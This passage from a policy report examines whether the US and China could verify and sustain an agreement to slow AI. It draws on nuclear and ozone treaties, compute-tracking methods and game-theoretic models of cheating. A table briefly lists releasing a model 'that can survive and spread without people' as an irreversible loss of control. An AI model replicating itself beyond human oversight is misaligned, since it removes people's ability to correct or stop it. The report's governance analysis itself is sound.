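### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987

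The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty went further and abolished a whole class of weapons, ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy a new such missile, the SS-20, in 1976. NATO responded by placing American missiles in western Europe from 1983. Some could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes, which left leaders little time to decide whether an alarm was real.

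Both sides now had something to give up. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to reduce military spending and was willing to accept unequal cuts. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The two countries could not check a total ban on mobile missiles by satellite, so each let the other's inspectors in. The inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, and each side could make up to 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, with a yearly limit that started at 20 and fell to 10. Inspectors also lived outside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors were allowed to scan the containers that came out.

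Secrecy limited even these inspections. The United States had demanded the right to visit any suspicious site, but it backed away from the demand when Soviet leaders agreed, because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own defence plants.

The regular inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in August 2019, and American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such missiles. By then the treaty had kept the banned missiles out of Europe for most of three decades, although both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons.

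According to Hatz, another researcher, Hickey, concluded from the treaty that AI inspectors would need a technical way to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. A scanner at Votkinsk could measure that difference, but AI chips look the same from the outside whether they are serving customers or training a new model.

### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary for the United States. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union among its founding members.

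The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time the Soviet Union joined the convention, it greatly expanded its biological weapons programme under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

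Foreign governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme of its own. The convention had no inspections that could have shown him he was wrong.

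The convention is still in force, and the United States destroyed its stockpile. But in 2001 it rejected a plan for inspections, which it thought would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much the same equipment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) draws a parallel with AI and warns that agreements without credible verification may add little security.

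### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

The Montreal Protocol dealt with an environmental danger rather than a weapon. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

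DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had long resisted regulation but came to support international limits in 1986. It was well placed to sell substitutes, and a worldwide rule would stop competitors from undercutting those substitutes with cheap CFCs. Commercial interest may have helped the Montreal Protocol, and it may also be one reason AI companies want rules that bind their rivals.

Members soon tightened the rules. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline to 1996. Poorer countries had more time, and a fund helped them pay for new equipment. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Gan cites the economist Scott Barrett's argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make joining and complying serve each country's own interest.

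Governments report their own production and trade, but scientists can also measure the gases in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Atmospheric measurements could not reveal a secret AI training run in this way.

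Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, which remains in force and has eliminated nearly 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 level by about 2066.

### Does AI meet the conditions that helped?

Rough parity helped the superpowers reach agreement in 1972, whereas its absence in 1946 had made a fair exchange almost impossible. The United States and China are much closer in AI than the United States and the Soviet Union were in atomic weapons in 1946. But nuclear parity was fairly stable, because a country that could survive an attack and retaliate gained little from more warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops adding strategic value. Near-parity in AI might therefore make a small advantage more tempting, as it does in the race models described earlier.

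Shared fear also helped governments reach agreements, though the fear that followed Hiroshima did not produce one in 1946. Whether governments fear the technology itself or only a rival's use of it matters. Loss of control over AI resembles ozone depletion because one country's carelessness could hurt everyone, including itself. But scientists could measure the ozone hole, and no AI accident has yet done comparable damage.

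The United States and the Soviet Union could count silos and missiles. AI also has large physical parts, mainly chips and data centres, and monitoring methods could make it possible to count them. The capabilities of a model are much harder to measure. Model weights, unlike an SS-20 missile, are also easy to copy, so a developer could delete a dangerous model in front of inspectors and keep another copy elsewhere.

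Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments could restrain most frontier development. The INF Treaty shows how the advantage of needing few parties can disappear as a third country builds up its own missiles. AI also involves powerful private companies, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its first decades.

Restraint was easier when countries had substitutes. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with other chemicals. The United States could give up biological weapons because it had nuclear ones, and the INF Treaty let both sides keep their missiles on submarines and aircraft. A country that slows AI development could still use existing models and develop specialised ones, for example to design medicines. This would preserve many of AI's benefits but would not replace the military or economic advantage a government expects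 from a much more capable general system.

The biggest mismatch with AI may be that the successful agreements restricted production, testing or deployment, but not most research. The international authority Baruch proposed would also have controlled dangerous research, and it was never created. With AI, much of the danger arises during development, before anyone outside the company sees the model. Like a missile test, a large training run takes place at a physical site, and it uses a lot of electricity, so a limit on training runs would have better precedents than a limit on ideas.

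### Can diplomacy keep up?

The agreements came long after the competition or the danger began. The starting points in this table are partly a matter of judgement. If we count from the first test of an intercontinental missile, for example, SALT I came only 15 years later.

| Agreement | Starting point | Year of agreement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | First American atomic test, 1945 | None | No agreement |
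| SALT I and ABM Treaty | First Soviet atomic test, 1949 | 1972 | 23 years |
| INF Treaty | First SS-20 deployments, 1976 | 1987 | 11 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Wartime American programme, 1943 | 1972 | 29 years |
| Montreal Protocol | Molina and Rowland's warning, 1974 | 1987 | 13 years |

The current race between chatbot developers began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, only four years ago. Even the SALT negotiations took two and a half years, while frontier developers now release new models every few months. If AI starts to automate its own development, the limits negotiators agree on could easily apply to systems that are already out of date.

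### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say that AI has many civilian uses, private companies develop it, software is hard to detect, and governments disagree about the danger. Limits on AI would meet far more commercial resistance than limits on nuclear weapons did, because more than a billion people already use AI, while nuclear weapons had no civilian customers.

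Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If that happens, limits on data centres will stop working even if every government obeys them. Uranium enrichment has also become more efficient since the 1940s, but making a bomb still takes specialised equipment and material that inspectors can look for.

Those who find the history encouraging do not claim that the technologies are alike. Gan argues from the few players and large shared stake mentioned earlier. Baker, whose study Hatz describes, thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear agreements if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Most of that preparation remains to be done.

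*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites precedents for its draft treaty, but only as evidence that governments can set up such arrangements, not that the arrangements would work for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention illustrates the difference. Countries negotiated it, signed it and brought it into force, but the Soviet Union, one of its founding members, violated it on an enormous scale.

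Hatz thinks nuclear history is useful even where AI is different, because it provides concepts and warnings and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 the American government proposed the Baruch Plan, which called for international ownership of nuclear technology that only the United States had mastered. This would normally have seemed absurd. A serious AI accident might make governments similarly open to radical ideas for a short time. But the Baruch Plan failed despite that openness, so having a proposal ready would not be enough.

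The Montreal Protocol offers a partial answer to the problem of speed. Its members first agreed to a modest cut in ozone-depleting chemicals, and within three years they agreed to a complete phase-out without having to negotiate a new treaty. An AI agreement could also begin with a small limit and provide for frequent revisions. But ozone protection became cheaper as companies developed better substitutes, while restraint in AI would probably mean giving up more as the potential rewards grew with each new generation of models.

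## Could rival countries check that each had slowed down?

The more a country could gain from a better AI model, the less its rival can rely on its promise not to build one. As in the stag hunt described earlier, two governments that both want to slow down may still race if neither is confident that the other will hold back. Verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement comply, could give them that confidence.

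*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out a detailed system of checks. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. One of the four, Peter Barnett, later summarised the system and asked what could make it unworkable. As Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes it, governments would:

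- put a ceiling on the amount of computation in any training run
- gather AI chips in monitored data centres
- track new chips from the factory onwards
- restrict research that would defeat the ceiling
- inspect each other's compliance.

Barnett argues that slowing AI would take largely the same inspectors and equipment as halting it. This is true for counting chips, but training runs would be harder to check under a slowdown. Inspectors would have to tell legal large runs from illegal ones, whereas a halt would make all large runs illegal.

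### A ceiling on training

The draft treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The ceiling for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP, because governments cannot recall powerful models that people have already downloaded.

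Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead chose a ceiling on training computation at which they thought models were safe with the methods of 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation, so the ceiling is strict. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight enforcement schemes, reports that two other proposals would allow 1,000 times as much as the draft treaty.

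Before a training run that needed permission, American and Chinese inspectors would examine the code, the training data and an estimate of the total computation. Both would have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. This would require skilled staff more than new technology. But it would work only for runs that developers declare, so inspectors would also have to know where the chips are.

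### Finding the chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and put it in a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling.

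Inspectors could count the chips at a registered site and compare their serial numbers with the register. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, though it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The number of large sites is manageable. In 2023 researchers estimated that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But the same researchers estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres drew more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s.

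Undeclared sites are a bigger problem. Large data centres are recognisable by their cooling equipment, and one computer program that searches satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each cluster would need to reach the treaty's ceiling. The times are scaled from Scher and colleagues' two-year figure, assuming that larger clusters work just as efficiently.

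| H100s | How easy the site is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling plant is unusually large for the building, so satellites can usually find it | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Cooling units look like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 2 years |

A country could therefore exceed the ceiling with a cluster it could hide almost anywhere. One such breach might do little harm, because the draft sets the ceiling below the level its authors consider dangerous. The two more permissive proposals set a ceiling 1,000 times higher, which even 10,000 H100s would need about three years to exceed. A higher ceiling is much easier to enforce, but it allows much more capable models.

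These descriptions also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a more thorough search would still leave about a million unaccounted for. Many of those are probably in ordinary businesses. Intelligence agencies may also be better at finding data centres than the public research suggests. Scher and colleagues propose that governments search sales records, interview technicians and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

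### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to control because so few companies can make them. Besides ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturers, the industry depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a registered data centre, and governments would give 14 days' notice before moving it again. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to control new chips today. If the tracking failed, governments could still halt production.

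Some chips could go missing in transit. Barnett cites a March 2026 case in which American prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. The United States would also need inspectors in China's own chip factories. Nuclear inspectors use record-keeping, seals and cameras every day, but no international body has yet applied these techniques to the chip industry.

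### What are the chips doing?

A registered data centre could still train a forbidden model while its owner claimed to be serving customers. Inspectors would look for clues in its power use, heat and network traffic, and could re-run samples of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between the chips, which would prevent training but still let the owner run finished models, because training with the methods of 2025 needed much faster connections.

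*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification methods into those built into chips, those that work outside the chips and those that rely on people. Using several together is safer, because a country trying to cheat would have to defeat them all. Methods built into the chips would be the most convenient, but current chips are not secure enough to stop a government that owns them from deceiving inspectors. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay at the sites, or the owners would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it.

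In November 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham published *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, which tests one method that works outside the chip. They measured Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and calculated how much work a dishonest operator could hide from a power meter. In the worst case, the meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's capacity for its declared work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because some types of calculation run faster than others. The amount an operator could in fact hide was at least 41 percent. When the inspector could re-run the declared work under known conditions and the operator accepted other restrictions, the most that could stay hidden fell to 5.9 percent.

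This is a large improvement, though even 5.9 percent may be too much. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that equals the work of 5,900 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's ceiling in about two days. The result also assumes a perfect meter and may differ for newer chips. Power meters would therefore be useful mainly alongside other checks.

Another proposal, from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), is to record all the data that passes between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. Inspectors could later compare the record with the work the owner declared. Neither country would have to trust a processor supplied by the other, which matters when both suspect hidden back doors. The method provides no evidence about chips at undeclared sites.

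### Watching researchers and suspected sites

The treaty would also restrict research into cheaper training methods, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier development. If many of them disappeared into a secret programme, other governments would probably notice.

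A handful of people with ordinary computers could still escape attention, and checks on research are much less developed than checks on chips. Research checks will also become less effective as AI systems do more of the research, because inspectors would then need to know what the models were working on. Monitoring scientists could help authoritarian governments control them. Scher and colleagues accept this danger because they think superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

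If one country suspected a secret site in another, it could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of approval, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, and its founding members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country could keep using its satellites and spies, but a country that was cheating could still block the inspections that mattered most.

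### Why the ceiling decays

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The geometric mean of those two figures is about 13.

Suppose training a dangerous model today would take 100,000 H100s. If training time and chip quality stay the same, the number of chips needed falls as follows.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Today | After one year | After two years |
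|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 100,000 | 33,000 | 11,000 |
| 13 times | 100,000 | 7,500 | 560 |
| 60 times | 100,000 | 1,700 | 28 |

At the low rate, satellites could still find the necessary cluster after two years. At the middle rate, the cluster would drop below 10,000 chips in less than 11 months, making it much harder to detect. In a little over three years, it would drop below 16 chips, the number anyone could own without registering. Governments could lower the limits, but they would then have to find many more clusters, and smaller ones.

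How quickly the computation needed will fall in the future is very uncertain. Past estimates come from a period when companies spent heavily on research and published much of it, so an effective research limit would slow the decline. But progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Governments can enforce the ceiling by counting chips, but its usefulness depends on the research limit, which is much harder to enforce.

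Compute-based limits have other weaknesses. Developers can improve a finished model's answers by letting it run longer, which uses no extra training computation. They can also divide training between sites. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with participants who did not need to trust each other. Frontier models are much more demanding to train, but better versions of this technique could let a country spread a large training run over many small, legal clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming chips out of their analysis, so they do not settle whether large numbers of these chips could be used to break an agreement.

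### Why use is harder to police than training

A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips, as well as versions saved during training. Even a developer that had deleted every copy could not prove it.

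Barnett therefore thinks governments must act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, and he includes in that category any model that could substantially help to build one. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 could help that much. That judgement looks less secure now that models write most of Anthropic's code. If a current model can already help that much, a limit on training would come too late to contain it. Inspectors would also have to check how people use the model, which could run on clusters small enough to hide in an office.

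Amodei's proposed waiting period has a similar problem, because developers could still use a new model for other work during the wait. To check compliance, an inspector would have to know whether the model was writing code for a customer or for the company's own researchers. A power meter can't show the difference. An embedded evaluator might notice it, but China and the United States would then each have to trust evaluators inside the other's companies.

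### When inspections reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom limit their weapons because inspectors with enough access to rule out cheating would also learn things that would help their own country in a war. Fear of cheating alone does not explain the rarity, they argue, because a country could reassure its rival by letting inspectors look everywhere.

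In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might secretly arm while another watches it. An agreement can work only if the watcher is likely enough to detect cheating but does not learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

Suppose a secret programme succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*, and the watcher detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability *τ*. The programme costs *k*, and success is worth *G* more than getting caught. The most the watcher can offer for compliance is *S*, which the cheat loses if it succeeds or is detected. If we ignore the model's small discount for future gains, the state will comply when:

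(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) · *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

For example, suppose *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1. If the programme has a 20 percent chance of success in each period, the watcher needs at least a 63 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 25 percent, the watcher needs at least 87 percent. If inspections with more than an 80 percent chance of detection would reveal too many military secrets, an agreement is possible in the slower case but not in the faster one. AI that speeds up AI research could also rule out an agreement, because a secret project would succeed sooner.

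If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however, an agreement would always be possible in the model, even with a very strong temptation to cheat.

Iraq in the 1990s shows how serious the conflict can be. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had concealed his weapons programmes. That office also protected him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspections even after he had stopped the programmes. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies could easily see such large ships being built. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain did not want inspectors to discover how weak its own were.

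Coe and Vaynman write that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That share shows that the cases were important, but not that secrecy caused all the spending. But the two also find the same difficulty in very different countries and periods.

### Military data centres

AI is more like the aircraft of the 1930s than like battleships, because armed forces and companies use similar chips, which are small and easy to move. Inspectors would therefore need close access. In a commercial data centre, they might see customers' data or steal a model. In a military one, they might also learn which AI systems the armed forces depend on and how to disable them.

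The treaty's register would create a related danger, because a military planner might see it as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that countries could more easily disable chips gathered in known places if their owner broke the agreement. The security risk would come on top of the staff and equipment in Gan's estimates of monitoring costs.

Exempting military sites would be simpler, but Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before an agreement, and military sites would be an obvious place to keep them. Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Similarly, the scanner at the Votkinsk missile factory could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. With power meters and traffic recorders, foreign inspectors could also stay out of the computer hall,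 though the readings would still show when a site was busy.

Coe and Vaynman suggest an independent monitor that reports only whether a country is complying. Both sides would have to trust the monitor, which could be hard because American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Countries could also allow each other a set number of AI chips at military sites. Inspectors would count the chips at the gate without asking what they are used for. This would protect most military secrets and limit how much a country could cheat, but the allowance would have to shrink as training came to need fewer chips.

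A government's willingness to accept inspections can also change. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. If the current leaders in Washington or Beijing refused inspections, their successors might still accept them.

### How could governments lose the ability to slow AI?

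Barnett identifies 15 developments, in four groups, that could make restraint much harder or impossible. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Owners defeating the monitoring |
| Training ceiling | Better algorithms; new approaches that need less training | Training across scattered sites; failure of research limits | None |
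| Dangerous models | Building one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive and spread without people | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; a less favourable balance of power | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he assumes a treaty that he helped to write. Other kinds of restraint, such as legal liability for harm, would depend less on chips. But his distinction between political and technical obstacles is useful, because a new president can accept inspections that a predecessor refused, but researchers who have found a cheaper way to train AI will still know it.

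Barnett also warns that there may be no clear sign before it is too late to regain control, so he recommends some relatively cheap steps now:

- Governments should find out where AI chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.
- They should keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections later.
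- They should pay for better monitoring tools, which must be able to withstand attacks by a state.
- They should make developers report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips.
- The United States and China should exchange information, for example about the locations of large data centres.

None of these steps would itself slow AI development, and most would be useful even if governments never agreed to a slowdown. They could still create serious political problems. China might see an American chip that reports its location as a spying device. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and the existing chip controls also push China to build its own supply chain, which would make tracking harder.

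Exchanging the locations of large data centres would probably give away the least, because satellites can already find most of them. The two governments could do this through the dialogue they set up in September. They could also test monitoring tools together at a few commercial sites. A failure there would expose fewer secrets than one at a military base, and it would show what to fix before a treaty depended on the tools.

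## What would keep a US–China agreement in force?

If inspectors could catch only some cheating, the United States and China would have to decide whether a joint pause was worth signing and, later, whether it was worth keeping. Gan studies these decisions in a small game in which two countries can accept a monitored pause, and each then either complies or secretly continues AI development.

### The temptation to cheat

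In Gan's example, each country values survival at 1 and full control of advanced AI at 4. They share control equally if both pause or both race. A catastrophe destroys all of this value, and its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country has a 90 percent chance of getting 3 (1 for survival and 2 for half of the control), which gives a payoff of 2.5 after subtracting 0.2. The other payoffs are calculated the same way, with country A's listed first.

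| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1, 1 |

Each country gains 1.5 from a joint pause compared with a race. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of this and saved development costs for 0.6. But if one country pauses, the other can get 3.2 by advancing secretly. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both race.

Monitoring changes the choice because a country that cheats might get caught. If inspectors discover the cheating within the response window, the other country restarts its own programme and both end up in a race worth 1. If they discover it too late, the cheating country keeps its 3.2. The threat to restart is believable in this example because racing is better for the other country than waiting while its rival advances, which is worth only 0.6.

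### How much monitoring is enough?

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a breakout in progress. They catch it within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). More monitoring deters cheating but also costs more, and neither country will pay more than it gains from the agreement. Cooperation is therefore possible only if both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable:

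*ξ*/*w* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)]

Here *C* is the payoff from a joint pause, *T* from a successful breakout and *R* from a race. Each unit of *m* costs each country *η*, which Gan sets at 27, and *ξ* measures how tempting a breakout is. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that a country will accept. If the countries differ, the agreement needs enough monitoring to deter the more tempted one, but no more than the one with less to gain will accept.

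In the example, *ξ* is 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month, and each country will accept the burden of up to 0.056. The two limits are equal at a window of 6.89 months, so any shorter window makes the agreement too burdensome.

The cheapest monitoring that deters a breakout has only a 32 percent chance of catching one in time. That is enough to deter because a country that gets caught loses the benefits of the agreement. But a government might want much better odds before trusting its security to inspectors. A 90 percent chance would require a rate of 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for.

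Even affordable monitoring does not guarantee cooperation. If each government expects the other to cheat, pausing is worth less than 1 on average, because inspectors might not report the cheating in time. Racing is worth 1, so both race. With such monitoring, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable outcomes, as in the stag hunt described earlier, and which one occurs depends on what each government expects of the other.

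### Why the agreement weakens with time

The two countries' AI models stay where they are during the pause, but Gan assumes that their compute keeps doubling every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips to work with, so it reaches the frozen frontier sooner. Gan takes the follower's catch-up time as the response window, which gives these figures:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
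|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9, about halfway through the planned 36-month pause. The leader's models are still as far ahead as they were on the first day, so a government that watched only that lead would miss the danger. By month 24, an agreement with enough monitoring is worth less to both countries than a race, which is worth 1, so both would rather race.

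Other terms or circumstances would move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
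| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8. By then, too little time remains for a country that breaks out to catch up before the pause is scheduled to end. Doubling the cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, already longer than the follower's catch-up time when the pause begins.

Matched safety research helps keep the agreement in force by making it more valuable. In Gan's simulations, the risk of catastrophe with a 36-month joint pause falls from 2.3 to 1.6 percent if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. When Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in the game, the value of a joint pause rises from 2.5 to 2.6 and the critical window shrinks to 5.44 months. The window does not shrink if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring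 by more than 27 percent.

Equal rivals have less time because each depends more on its own research. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement with such a rival possible at the start.

If the countries are also equally capable, a country that breaks the agreement takes the lead immediately. The response window then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible at Gan's baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4.

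### Which of these results can we rely on?

In every version of Gan's example that starts with a response window, the window shrinks during the pause as long as compute keeps growing. Doubling the takeoff period from 18 to 36 months moves the final date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. Gan's equations also imply that the window would stay the same if the agreement froze compute as well as capability.

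The date is much less reliable, because Gan chose the national payoffs for illustration and the risks in the game are milder than those in the takeoff model. With the takeoff model's risks, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At first a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by restarting, and the follower knows this. Safety research during the pause eventually makes the leader's threat to restart believable. So fear of AI makes governments value an agreement more, but can also weaken the threat that enforces it. If Gan starts from a 25 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75 percent, the countries have less to gain from an agreement, and cooperation lasts only a few days.

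The game also assumes that a breakout is decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader, but in Gan's simulation the leader still finishes the takeoff first after restarting on schedule. A follower would therefore gain from a breakout only if it could use a temporary lead, for example to threaten its rival. The cost of monitoring also leaves out the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle.

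The terms must also look fair enough to keep. Gan finds that if the leader would win 60 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement fails after month 2.9. This supports several critics quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, who doubt that China would accept permanent second place or that the United States would accept a tie. Gan's result suggests that a deal favouring the United States might be easier to sell in Washington but harder to enforce.

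### Plan A

*AI 2040 Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed proposal for such a deal. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It describes how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the delay, the group's scenario has superintelligence arriving in 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

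The plan has four main stages.

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race. They declare their chips and temporarily stop training new models.
2. In the early 2030s companies resume training in data centres that both countries can audit. Companies must publish their algorithms, and the two governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate.
3. In 2035 development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Very large numbers of these AI systems work on alignment under close guard.
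4. In 2040 development restarts, if the systems are safe enough. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the time before this as "a cautious decade spent solving alignment".

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who helped write some of Plan A, explains why China might join. In the scenario, China shares American fears about losing control of AI and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

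Alexander also explains that the plan doesn't aim for a pause of several decades partly because treaties break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The group also estimates that 1.5 percent of existing chips would escape the search, and that a secret project using them could produce superintelligence in a little over a decade.

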